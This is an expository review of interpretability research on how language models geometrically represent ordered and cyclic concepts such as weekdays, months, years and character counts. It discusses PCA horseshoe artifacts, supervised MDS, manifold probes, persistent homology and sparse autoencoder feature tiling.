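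Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explained the bend using votes in the US House of Representatives. They took the votes of 401 members on 669 roll calls in 2005 and measured the distance between two members by how often the two disagreed. They used multidimensional scaling (MDS), which turns a table of distances into a map of points. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. MDS on the ordinary distances between activations gives the same map as PCA, so the explanation also applies to PCA of activations.

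Their model of one party spaces its members evenly along a left-right scale from 0 to 1. Given exact distances |x − y|, MDS would recover a straight line. But they assumed that distances are reliable only between similar members, so they used 1 − e^(−|x − y|), which grows more slowly as members get further apart. They put this where MDS expects a squared distance, and the first two coordinates came out as approximately

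sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)).

The first coordinate runs from one end of the party to the other, while the second rises towards the middle and then falls. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe, with the members still in order along it.

A simpler version shows where the bend comes from. Suppose the centroid moves one unit from each value to the next, always at right angles to every earlier step, like a staircase that never uses the same direction twice. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between values i and j is then |i − j|, and Diaconis and colleagues note that much of their analysis still holds with this in place of the exponential. For n values numbered from 0, the k-th principal component is a wave:

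cos(πk(i + ½)/n).

The first component is half a wave, the second a full wave and the third a wave and a half. With seven values, the first two account for 63% and 17% of the variance, and plotting these two components against each other gives an arch. The arch reflects a real bend in the path, because Monday and Sunday are only 2.45 units apart although six steps separate them. But the second component does not represent a second property of the days, and the arch does not mean that the ends are closing into a circle.

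Neuroscientists have run into the same problem with recordings that change over time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss work by Shinn in which PCA produced oscillating components from signals that were merely smooth or shifted in time. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple case. Every neuron has the same bell-shaped response z(t), but each recording is off by a small time τ, so that

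z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t).

The slope z′ now varies from neuron to neuron and appears as a separate component. Further terms add more components, and together these components look like waves, although nothing in the data oscillates. Smooth noise could also produce wave-like components in centroids for years or numbers, since texts about neighbouring years share much of their vocabulary.

Plotting only the later components can make an open sequence look like a loop. In the staircase with a hundred years, 1900 to 1999, the second and third components trace a curve that crosses itself, with 1916 and 1983 at almost the same point. Engels and colleagues mostly found their circles for weekdays and months beyond the first component, which held the concept's strength. If the first component holds the order instead, leaving it out removes the best evidence that the sequence is open.

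Engels and colleagues presented the years of the twentieth century as a circle, like weekdays and months. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work for a U-shape. 1900 and 1999 would be neighbours on a circle but at opposite ends of a U. The two years are far apart in time, but a model might place them close together because of their last two digits. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers includes a circle of period 100, on which 99 comes just before 0.

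### Measuring the distances directly

The full matrix of distances between centroids avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional plot. A useful summary is the average distance between values one step apart, two steps apart and so on. For seven days in a perfect ring, these averages rise and then fall back (1, 1.80, 2.25, 2.25, 1.80, 1). On the staircase, they keep rising, from 1 to 2.45, and in a simplex they stay at 1.

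Three more measurements separate the shapes. The first is the end-to-end gap, measured as before in units of the typical distance between neighbours. The second is the share of the variance between centroids in each of the top two components. The third is the shortest closed tour, which visits every centroid once and returns to its start. A computer can check all 360 possible tours of seven days without fitting a probe. These are the results for perfect shapes.

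| Arrangement | Monday to Sunday | Variance in top two components | Shortest closed tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6 | 100% + 0% | Calendar order, tied with 15 others |
| Arc (half circle) | 3.86 | 80% + 20% | Calendar order |
| Staircase | 2.45 | 63% + 17% | Calendar order |
| Ring | 1 | 50% + 50% | Calendar order |
| Simplex | 1 | 17% + 17% | All 360 tied |

No single column is enough to tell these shapes apart. The end-to-end gap is the same for a ring and a simplex, and the shortest tour follows the calendar for both an arc and a ring. A tour that follows the calendar is good evidence of order, since a random tour would do so with a probability of only 1 in 360. Telling whether the sequence is closed requires comparing the tour's longest step with the others. In a ring, the steps are about equal, but in an open sequence the step from Sunday back to Monday is much longer than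 the rest.

The top two components can also account for little of the variance when a ring is present. If each day has its own direction in addition to its place on the ring, those extra directions account for some of the variance and add the same amount to every squared distance between days. The average distance still rises and falls with the number of steps between days, but less steeply.

Sampling error has a similar effect. If each centroid is an average over m independent sentences, and σ² is the total variance of the activations around it, the expected squared distance between two centroids is too large by 2σ²/m. This makes any arrangement look more like a simplex. The remedy is to split the sentences into two halves and compute centroids a and b from each. The product

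(aᵢ − aⱼ)·(bᵢ − bⱼ)

estimates the squared distance without this bias, because the errors in the two halves are independent.

### Scoring rival shapes

Tiblias and colleagues introduced supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), which compares candidate shapes. The researcher describes each shape as a table of ideal distances between labels, and SMDS measures how well a linear projection of the activations can match that table.

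1. Scale the labels to run from 0 to 1 and compute the ideal distance d for every pair.
2. Use MDS to turn these distances into target coordinates, here in three dimensions.
3. Fit a linear map W from the activations to the target coordinates with ridge regression.
4. Score the map on held-out activations x with the stress

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

A lower stress S means a better fit, but Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. If δ is the difference between two labels, the ideal distance is δ for a line, 2 sin(πδ/2) for a semicircle and 2 sin(πδ) for a circle. The first and last labels, where δ = 1, are 2 apart on the semicircle but coincide on the circle. For a logarithmic line, the ideal distance is the difference between the labels' logarithms. For clusters, it is 0 between equal labels and 1 between different labels.

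They tested these shapes on prompts about three people, each with a date, time or duration. One example began with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January" and asked who had been first. The label was the correct person's date. They used only prompts the model answered correctly. The table gives the average scores for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B over 500 random resamples of the data.

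| Concept | Line | Logarithmic line | Semicircle | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | 2.01 | 1.60 | 2.38 | 2.61 |
| Time of day | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| Historical events, 1900 to 2000 | 1.65 | 1.66 | 1.87 | 1.62 |
| Duration, 1 day to 4 years | 1.87 | 3.27 | 2.05 | 1.48 |
| Frequency, daily to every 6 years | 1.95 | 3.66 | 2.02 | 1.78 |

The same shapes fitted best in three other instruction-tuned models (two Llama and one Qwen), with a circle for dates and times of day and a logarithmic line for durations and frequencies. Tiblias and colleagues caution that the logarithmic result may come from their dataset, because the labels for durations and frequencies were spaced roughly logarithmically.

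For twentieth-century events, the semicircle fitted better than the circle in all four models, with roughly a quarter to a third less stress (if the logarithm is natural). This is evidence against 1900 and 2000 being neighbours. The circle fitted better in two other models, which had no instruction tuning, but both scored below 0.9 for either shape. Calendar dates with shuffled labels scored about as well, so these two fits are weak evidence. The prompts named events, such as the day Pius X became Pope, and the model had to recall the year. Years written as digits could still lie on a circle of period 100.

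The winning margins should be interpreted with care. In ten-fold cross-validation, the best shape often did not differ significantly from the second and third. Tiblias and colleagues then used the 500 resamples and found a clear winner for nearly every task. But averaging over more resamples shrinks the standard error without adding new sentences, so even a tiny difference eventually becomes statistically significant. The reported standard errors of about 0.005 imply that single resamples varied by about 0.1.

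A result that favours clusters is harder to interpret. When the question was who had done something in a particular season, clusters scored highest in the Gemma model, at 6.85, but the circle scored 6.49 and the line 6.41. A linear map into three dimensions can place four well-separated centroids anywhere, so these scores mainly show that the four groups are compact and far apart, and are poor evidence that the seasons have no order. With only two groups, warm and cold months, every shape scored the same except the circle, which places the labels 0 and 1 on the same point.

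Shuffling the labels as a control lowered the score for dates on a circle by 0.9 to 2.1. This drop shows that the activations contain the date, but it doesn't show that the dates are arranged in order around a circle, so this control can't identify the shape either.

Tiblias and colleagues suggest that several shapes score well because models may hold several valid representations of the same concept. A single curve could also explain these scores. The staircase contains waves of many lengths, so one linear map can project it onto a line, another onto a semicircle and a third onto something close to a circle. Noise then determines which of these projections is clearest. Asking which functions of the label a linear map can recover may be more useful than asking which shape fits best.

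### Learning which functions are readable

The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026) introduces in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, finds these functions from the data. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year z. The Manifold Probe learns both the weights w and a function f(z) that they can predict, by minimising

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz.

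The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. Each function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which rules out a constant, and must be uncorrelated with the functions already found. The probe therefore returns a list, starting with the most readable function. A second regression predicts the activations from these functions and finds a direction uₖ for each function fₖ. The estimated curve is

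φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

If the activations lay on a straight line, the only readable function would be z itself. On a ring, a cosine and a sine would be equally readable. On a staircase, waves of higher and higher frequency would also be readable, until noise hid them.

Modell applied the probe to Llama-2-7B, using two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. After filtering, they contained 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. Modell fitted the probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. For release dates, the most readable function was almost exactly the year, so the ordinary year probe already used the best single target. But further functions of the year were also readable on the test set, so the representation of time curves through several dimensions. For places, the best function was more readable than either latitude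 or longitude, and three functions were clearly more readable than the rest.

He then rotated the leading functions so that each was close to zero over most of its range. The 32 rotated functions for places were often concentrated on single states, and the five for time on periods of about a decade. This resembles the broad, overlapping labels that Gurnee and Tegmark couldn't rule out. But the time result may partly result from the choice of five functions. Smooth waves can often be combined into separate bumps, and five bumps spread over 70 years would each cover about 14 years, even if the model had no special representation of decades. The test R² for these functions was only 0.34 to 0.44, so they date individual works only roughly.

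Modell also added points from the time curve to the model's activations at the end of a work's title. In 1,400 prompts about release dates, this made the model more likely to answer with a year close to the chosen one. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had disappeared by layer 20. He compared these runs only with unedited ones, so it is unclear whether a straight direction would have worked as well as the curve.

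The method works best with many examples. Modell estimates that leading models might need tens of thousands, or a PCA first to reduce the number of dimensions. The method also needs many different values. With only seven weekdays, any list of seven numbers is a function of the day, and a smoothness penalty does little to narrow the choice. The learned functions could help settle the dispute over whether the years 1900 to 1999 form a circle. If 1900 and 1999 are neighbours, every readable function should take similar values at both, and the penalty doesn't force this.

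### Detecting loops with persistent homology

Persistent homology detects loops in a set of points without assuming an order for the points or a shape for the loop. The method joins every pair of points closer than a distance r and fills in each triangle whose three sides are present. As r grows from zero, a loop appears when a chain of joined points closes around a hole and disappears when filled triangles cover the hole. A loop that lasts over a wide range of r is better evidence of a ring than one that disappears almost at once.

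For seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 2 sin(π/7), or 0.87, apart. At that distance neighbours join and form a loop. The loop remains at 1.56, when points two steps apart join, because the new triangles cover only the rim. At 1.95 every pair is joined and the loop is filled in. In a simplex, every pair joins at the same distance, so no loop appears. A line, an arc and the staircase have no loop either, because the two ends are always the last pair to join.

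The ratio of the distance at which the loop disappears to the distance at which it appears doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. For seven days, this ratio is at most 2.25. If each day also has its own direction, and these directions together account for as much variance as the ring, the ratio falls to 1.41 even with no sampling error. The ratio is 3.35 for an evenly spaced ring of twelve months and about 28 for one of a hundred years, so a loop through a hundred years would be much harder to mistake for noise than one through seven days.

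Random points can also form short-lived loops, especially after projection onto two components. Researchers should therefore compute the loop from the full distance matrix and compare its ratio with the ratios for random centroids that have the same variance along each component. They should also check the order of the days around the loop, because the method ignores labels and would find the same loop if the days were in alphabetical order.

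A clear loop through the centroids for the seven days of the week shows that the gap between Sunday and Monday is similar to the other gaps and that the points surround a hole. It doesn't show whether the activations form a continuous circle or seven separate clusters at the corners of a heptagon, because both give exactly the same result.

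## What sparse autoencoder features show of ordered and circular sets

A researcher has to suspect that the weekdays or the months form a ring before testing their centroids for one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) receives no labels, so searching its dictionary might reveal rings that nobody had thought to look for. Rings are hard to find this way because a ring spans a plane and each SAE feature is a single direction.

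### Why sparsity favours many similar directions

An SAE computes each entry of z from the activation h as

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ),

so an entry is either zero or positive. Researchers call an entry and its dictionary direction a feature, and the feature is active when its entry is above zero. Covering a ring around zero with two perpendicular axes takes four features, one for each end of each axis, and nearly every point on the ring then needs two of them at once.

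More directions around the ring reduce the cost. Suppose that m directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. To rebuild a point exactly from the two nearest directions, the SAE needs entries with an average sum of

tan(π/m) / (π/m),

which falls towards 1 as m grows. Many SAEs penalise this sum. Others limit the number of active features, and for them it matters how much error remains when only the nearest direction is active.

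| Directions | Cosine between neighbours | Average sum of entries | Squared error with one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs of these three sizes on points from a circle. The feature directions spread around the circle, with each feature active over a short arc, a pattern called tiling. Adding features kept lowering the total loss slightly until the circle held dozens of them.

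Engels and colleagues had run a similar experiment with SAEs of two and ten features. The two-feature SAE used both features for every point, while the ten-feature SAE used only a few at a time. They noted that a circle has no natural choice of feature directions, since rotating all ten by the same angle would fit just as well.

### Searching a dictionary for rings

If an SAE covers a ring with many similar directions, finding a group of such directions may point to a ring. Engels and colleagues developed a three-step search based on this idea.

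1. Compute the cosine similarity between dictionary directions and sort them into clusters of similar ones.
2. Take one cluster, run the SAE on many activations and set every entry outside the cluster to zero. The dictionary then turns the remaining entries into a partial reconstruction of each activation. Skip the activations for which no feature in the cluster is active.
3. Run PCA on the partial reconstructions and inspect the planes of neighbouring components (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on), either by eye or with a statistical test.

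The search recovered both circles almost exactly on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes. The researchers then applied it to GPT-2, sorting about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. They looked through roughly 500 of the clusters by hand and found rings for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century.

The Mistral 7B dictionary had 65,536 directions, too many for the same clustering method. A second method linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5 and treated each connected set as a cluster. On a circle around zero, neighbours stay linked only if they are at most 60 degrees apart, so a chain around the circle needs at least six directions. The method gave about 2,700 clusters. Inspecting about 2,000 of them turned up the weekdays and months again, but no other clear example. A much lower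 cut-off merged all the directions into one cluster, and a much higher one separated them all.

The calendar order in these plots is good evidence of an ordered arrangement, because the search never used the calendar. With 360 possible orders and four planes to choose from, the chance of a match by luck is only about 1%. The search alone doesn't show that the model uses the ring, but editing Mistral's activations in the plane it found changed the model's answers.

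### Two indices for a plane

Inspecting thousands of plots by eye is slow, so Engels and colleagues also scored the planes automatically, using two indices. The indices measure how far the points in a plane are from being reducible, in the sense introduced at the start.

The separability index tests for independent parts. Let f be a point's position in the plane, and let a and b be its two coordinates after some rotation. The index is the mutual information between a and b, at the rotation that makes it smallest:

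S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. If some rotation makes the two coordinates independent, S is zero. The researchers tried 1,000 angles and estimated the probabilities by counting points in a 40-by-40 grid.

The mixture index tests for parts that are never active together. If a plane holds two such features, many points have a value of zero along one of the axes and therefore crowd onto a line. The index is the largest share of points that fits into one narrow strip:

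M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the direction v and the constant c set the position of the strip. Its half-width is ε times the typical distance of the points from its centre line, and they set ε to 0.1. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best strip holds about 22% of them.

A good candidate has a high S and a low M. Ranking the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M), using averages over the planes, put the weekdays 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Sorting the clusters by each index separately and using the better of the two positions gave ranks of 8, 105 and 12.

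Given these ranks, the score is a useful filter, since anyone who inspected the top 30 clusters would have found all three rings. It is much weaker as a detector, because at least 25 of the top 28 clusters were not among the rings they had identified, and the months' rank depended heavily on how they combined the indices. They had also found the three rings by eye before ranking the clusters, so the test can't show how many other rings the clustering missed.

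The indices also don't measure order. Suppose seven tight clumps lie at random positions in a plane. Knowing one coordinate of a point usually identifies its clump, and so its other coordinate, and a narrow strip covers only a few clumps. A cluster with this layout would score about as well as a ring, which may explain some of the high-ranking clusters without an obvious meaning. Engels and colleagues list other possible reasons for finding so few rings: they may have failed to recognise some, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many rings.

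### Counting the characters in a line

Researchers at Anthropic found a much longer ordered set in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how the model breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space. Its input is a list of tokens, which don't come with character counts.

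Researchers re-wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku predicted the line breaks well at every width. They then averaged the activity of each feature at each character count, using features from a ten-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. Ten features rose and fell smoothly with the count. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Features for higher counts were active over wider ranges.

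The 150 centroids, one for each count, lay along a twisted curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six principal components. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which would normally suggest a line. A reconstruction from only the ten features followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Single activations encode the count somewhat imprecisely, since a classifier trained to read it from them had a typical error of five characters.

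The curve has a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Centroids for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, those further apart point in somewhat opposite directions, and those further still are slightly similar again. In their explanation, it would take about 150 dimensions for every count to resemble only its close neighbours. The best approximation of that arrangement in a few dimensions keeps only its longest waves, which leaves ripples. A simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its neighbours and repelled by the rest, produced the same ripples.

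Waves in the principal components alone would be weak evidence of a rippling curve, because the staircase from the previous section also produces them. But in a long staircase, the cosine between centroids falls below zero and never becomes positive again. The renewed similarity between centroids in Haiku therefore suggests that the curve actually ripples.

Two interventions connected the curve to the model's behaviour. The first deleted the curve's subspace from an early layer, which had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The second used a test sentence with 42 characters on the current line and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count. Changing only the subspace's six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

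### Comparing two counts by rotation

The token for a line break holds the width k of the line that it ends, on a curve similar to the one for the current count i. An attention head compares the two tokens with a score of the form

(Q x)·(K y),

where x is the activation at the current token, y is the activation at the earlier line break, and Q and K are the head's matrices. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices rotate one curve against the other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. On a single circle, with θᵢ and θₖ as the angles for the count and the width, the score would be

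cos(θₖ − θᵢ − φ),

which is highest when the width is ahead of the count by the angle φ. The real curve has more dimensions, but a combination of such circles describes it nearly as well as PCA does.

This comparison would not work if each activation held its number along a single direction, because the score would then be proportional to i × k. At 38 characters, a line of text 40 characters wide would score 1,520 and one 80 wide would score 3,040, although only the first is nearly full. This is a good reason for a model to store a quantity on a curve, even when a straight line could hold it.

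One such head isn't precise enough to show how many characters remain. One head's output was nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but other heads in the layer had different offsets, and their outputs differed between these two cases. Together, the heads' outputs traced a curve as the number of characters remaining changed, with 92% of its variance in two dimensions.

Later in the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a random line break above a random other token 91% of the time.

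Building the count also takes several heads. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a line, and only their sum forms the curve. Five heads in this layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, it drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly related to code.

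### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues regard these results as having two equivalent descriptions. In the discrete one, Haiku has ten counting features, and the count depends on which are active and how strongly. In the continuous one, the count is a position along a single curve. The discrete description is correct but needlessly complicated, because it gives a head a separate weight for every pair of count and width features, whereas the continuous one needs only a rotation. They call this extra complication a "complexity tax".

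Good evidence supports the continuous interpretation of character counts. Ten features represent 150 counts, so most counts lie between the features' peaks, and the strengths of two or three active features are enough to locate them. The smooth rise and fall of each feature is weaker evidence, because averaging over a noisy count would smooth even an abrupt switch. But an error of about five characters is small compared with stretches of twenty, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole shape.

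Each weekday can have its own feature. Seven features arranged in calendar order around a ring could reflect either a continuous curve or seven separate states with nothing in between. This arrangement therefore doesn't settle whether positions between the days carry meaning.

The features were still needed to find the curve. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching alone, and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. For instance, they hadn't separated line width from character count, and they hadn't expected to find the width only at line breaks. Even with the features, the differences between individual features became clear only on text with controlled line widths.

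### When tiles crowd out other concepts

An SAE that can always reduce its loss by tiling a common curve more finely might never get round to rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues studied this as an allocation problem. An SAE with N features in total assigns nᵢ of them to concept i, which occurs with frequency pᵢ, and minimises

Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N.

If a concept's frequency falls with its rank i as pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), and its loss falls with the number n of features assigned to it as L(n) ∝ n^−β, then the best allocation is nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). When β is larger than α, extra features that tile the same concept soon stop helping, and the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. When β is smaller than α, that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so an ever larger share of the dictionary goes to tiles. In a simulation with one curved concept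 and a β far below α, an SAE with 100 million features found only three million concepts.

Whether real SAEs have this problem depends on two unknown numbers, α and β. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05. To estimate α, they plotted how often features fire in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They took these to imply an α between 0.5 and 0.7, which would mean these SAEs have the problem. But under their definition the slope is −(1+α), so α is negative and these SAEs avoid the problem. Another estimate, based on how quickly language models improve with size, gives an α of 0.07 to 0.34, though they describe it as highly speculative.

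The strongest evidence against the problem comes from rings with a varying radius. When the points lay between 0.5 and 2 units from the centre, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension, which is the solution with axes. The formula for z suggests why. On a circle of radius 1, a feature with a threshold of 0.9 is active within 26 degrees of its direction. At radius 2 it is active within 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. A fixed threshold can therefore mark out a short arc only if the radius hardly changes.

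The clustering search found clusters of similar directions, so the SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral must have tiled at least some rings. An SAE that covered a ring with perpendicular axes would leave no such cluster. Engels and colleagues found that the radius of the weekday ring varies with the strength of the concept, which could favor perpendicular axes. The tiling may have occurred because the weekday activations sit in seven clumps, unlike the evenly spread points in the toy experiments. A varying radius should also matter less in a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest entries instead of applying a fixed threshold.

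In one set of Gemma Scope SAEs, few features had a nearly identical neighbour. When the cosine similarity with a neighbour was above 0.97, that neighbour had usually stopped firing. However, looking for cosines above 0.97 would miss an ordinary tiling of a circle by ten or twenty features, because evenly spaced directions on a circle are that close only when there are at least 26 of them.

In Haiku, crosscoders of different sizes divided the character count into similar ranges, although some features split further by line width. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the first range, whereas an evenly filled ring has no such starting point.

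### Where dictionaries break a shape up

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve. In the ideal case, which they call capture, one small group of features S rebuilds every point x on the curve:

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, with the sum over the features in S,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and S has no more features than the curve's space has dimensions. In shattering, different stretches of the curve have almost entirely different active features. In dilution, the active features overlap from one stretch to the next, but no small group accounts for the whole curve.

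They first trained SAEs on mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best with a limit of about four active features at a time. Unrelated shapes had to share features when the limit was lower, and many redundant features were active at each point when it was higher.

They then trained SAEs of five types on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the explained variance levelled off only after they had added many more features than there were dimensions, which they interpret as dilution. Part of the excess is unavoidable, because feature activations can't be negative and a ring around zero therefore needs at least three directions in its plane. An SAE can fail the test for capture and still preserve a curve's shape. The ten counting features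 in Haiku would also fail, because their curve has only six main dimensions, yet they describe the count very well.

A single feature for years can be misleading. Most of the SAEs learned some features that fire for years with the same last digit and others that fire for years in the same decade. A feature that fires for 1907, 1917 and 1927 fits a circle of period 10, like the one in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix for numbers, better than it fits one stretch of a timeline.

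For the weekdays, they sampled points throughout the space of the top three principal components and coloured each point by its most active SAE feature. Each day had its own region, with boundaries that depended on the type of SAE. The map mainly shows how the SAE divides the space, because it also colours points where the language model's activations may never fall.

Individual features also differed between SAEs. But when Bhalla and colleagues compared the SAEs only on activations from one curve, the overall pattern of activity matched closely. A finding about the curve's shape is therefore more likely to replicate in another SAE than a finding about a single feature.

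### Which features belong together

The clustering search assumes that the features of one ring point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues dispute this, because features that cover distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. They took three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, compared five ways of sorting the nine into the right groups, and found that cosine similarity between the features' directions failed to do so.

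One of the two methods that worked best counted how often one feature is active when another is. The other was an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It sets sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and to −1 if not, and fits

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ accounts for the direct link between features i and j. Jᵢⱼ is positive for features that reconstruct a curve together and negative for features that are active on different parts of it.

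The comparison may be unfair to cosine similarity. If the three features for each concept were the first picks of the step-by-step selection, each was chosen to explain what the others missed, which favours directions far apart. When three directions are evenly spaced around a ring, each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. The search by Engels and colleagues needs only neighbouring tiles to be similar, because a chain of neighbours can link the whole ring. They also suggested combining cosine similarity with a measure of how often features are active together.

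Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider it an unreliable workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things. The couplings also don't reveal an order. Seven dog breed features could exclude each other just as seven weekday features do, so a researcher who finds such a group still has to measure the distances between its centroids to find any order.

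## How word statistics produce circles and number lines

The order in these arrangements could come from how often people use words together. People mention January with February more often than with August, and a model that learns only such patterns can arrange the months in a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a theory that predicts the shape from word counts, without fitting a probe.

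### From word counts to vectors

The theory concerns word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that gives each word one vector, whatever the sentence. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur near each other. The theory starts from a table M with an entry for every pair of words:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

The entry is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur together three times as often. The entries stay close to ln(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)), which is about 1.1 in the second case.

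An eigenvector of M is a pattern v, with one number for each word, that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv. The eigenvalue λ measures how strong the pattern is in the table. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that word2vec, a well-known embedding method, approximately gives word i the coordinates

√|λ₁| v₁(i), √|λ₂| v₂(i), …

for the strongest patterns. If the embeddings have enough dimensions and no eigenvalue is negative, the shape formed by the months depends only on their own 12-by-12 block of the table. Predicting the shape then means finding the eigenvectors of that block.

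### Why the months form a ring

1. Number the months from 0 to 11, and suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval d between them. Call it C(d). December and January then have the same entry as June and July. Each row of the block is the row above shifted by one place, and mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.
2. Multiply the block by a wave with n cycles a year, cos(2πnk/12). The result for month j is

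   Σₖ C(k − j) cos(2πnk/12) = λₙ cos(2πnj/12), where λₙ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πnd/12).

The sine terms cancel because C is the same for d months forward and d months back. The block therefore only rescales the cosine wave with n cycles, so that wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave with n cycles is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. Month j therefore has coordinates proportional to √λ₁ cos(2πj/12), √λ₁ sin(2πj/12), √λ₂ cos(4πj/12), √λ₂ sin(4πj/12) and so on. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, the top two principal components show twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order.

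How round the result looks depends on C. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval. They measure intervals so that a whole year has length 2, and use exp(−Δ/σ) for an interval Δ, summed over all the ways round the year. For many evenly spaced values, the wave with n cycles then has the amplitude

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

Variance is proportional to the square of the amplitude. With σ = 1 (half a year), the second wave has (1 + π²) / (1 + 4π²), or 27%, of the variance of the first. (The exact formula for twelve months gives 29%.) The second wave rises and falls twice a year, which bends the ring into a saddle shape. The two variances get closer as σ shrinks, with a ratio of 79% at σ = 0.1, and the months approach a simplex as σ approaches zero.

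In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) had already noticed such bending in real activations. They added a third component to Engels and colleagues' plots of weekdays and months for Mistral 7B, and the apparent circles rose and fell along it.

### Years and other open sequences

The years from 1900 to 2000 don't wrap round, so the rows of their block can't either, and the waves have to fit between two ends. Let x run from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last, and let co-occurrence again fall as exp(−|x − y|/σ). Karkada and colleagues show that the components alternate between sin(kx) and cos(kx), with the average subtracted from the cosine. The allowed values of k are the positive solutions of

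tan k = −σk for the sines, and

tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines.

The amplitude formula is the same, with k in place of πn. The table gives the first four waves for σ = 1. Each wave takes up two components on a cycle, a cosine and a sine, and one on an open sequence.

| Wave | Cycle: turns per round | Cycle: variance | Open: turns from end to end | Open: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
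| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 27% | 1.05 | 43% |
| 3 | 3 | 12% | 1.56 | 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 7% | 2.02 | 12% |

With σ = 2, the first two open waves exactly match those that Diaconis and colleagues derived for members of the US House, because both derivations use the same exponential decline. The arch in a PCA plot of years can therefore come directly from word counts. The third and fourth components add ripples to the arch.

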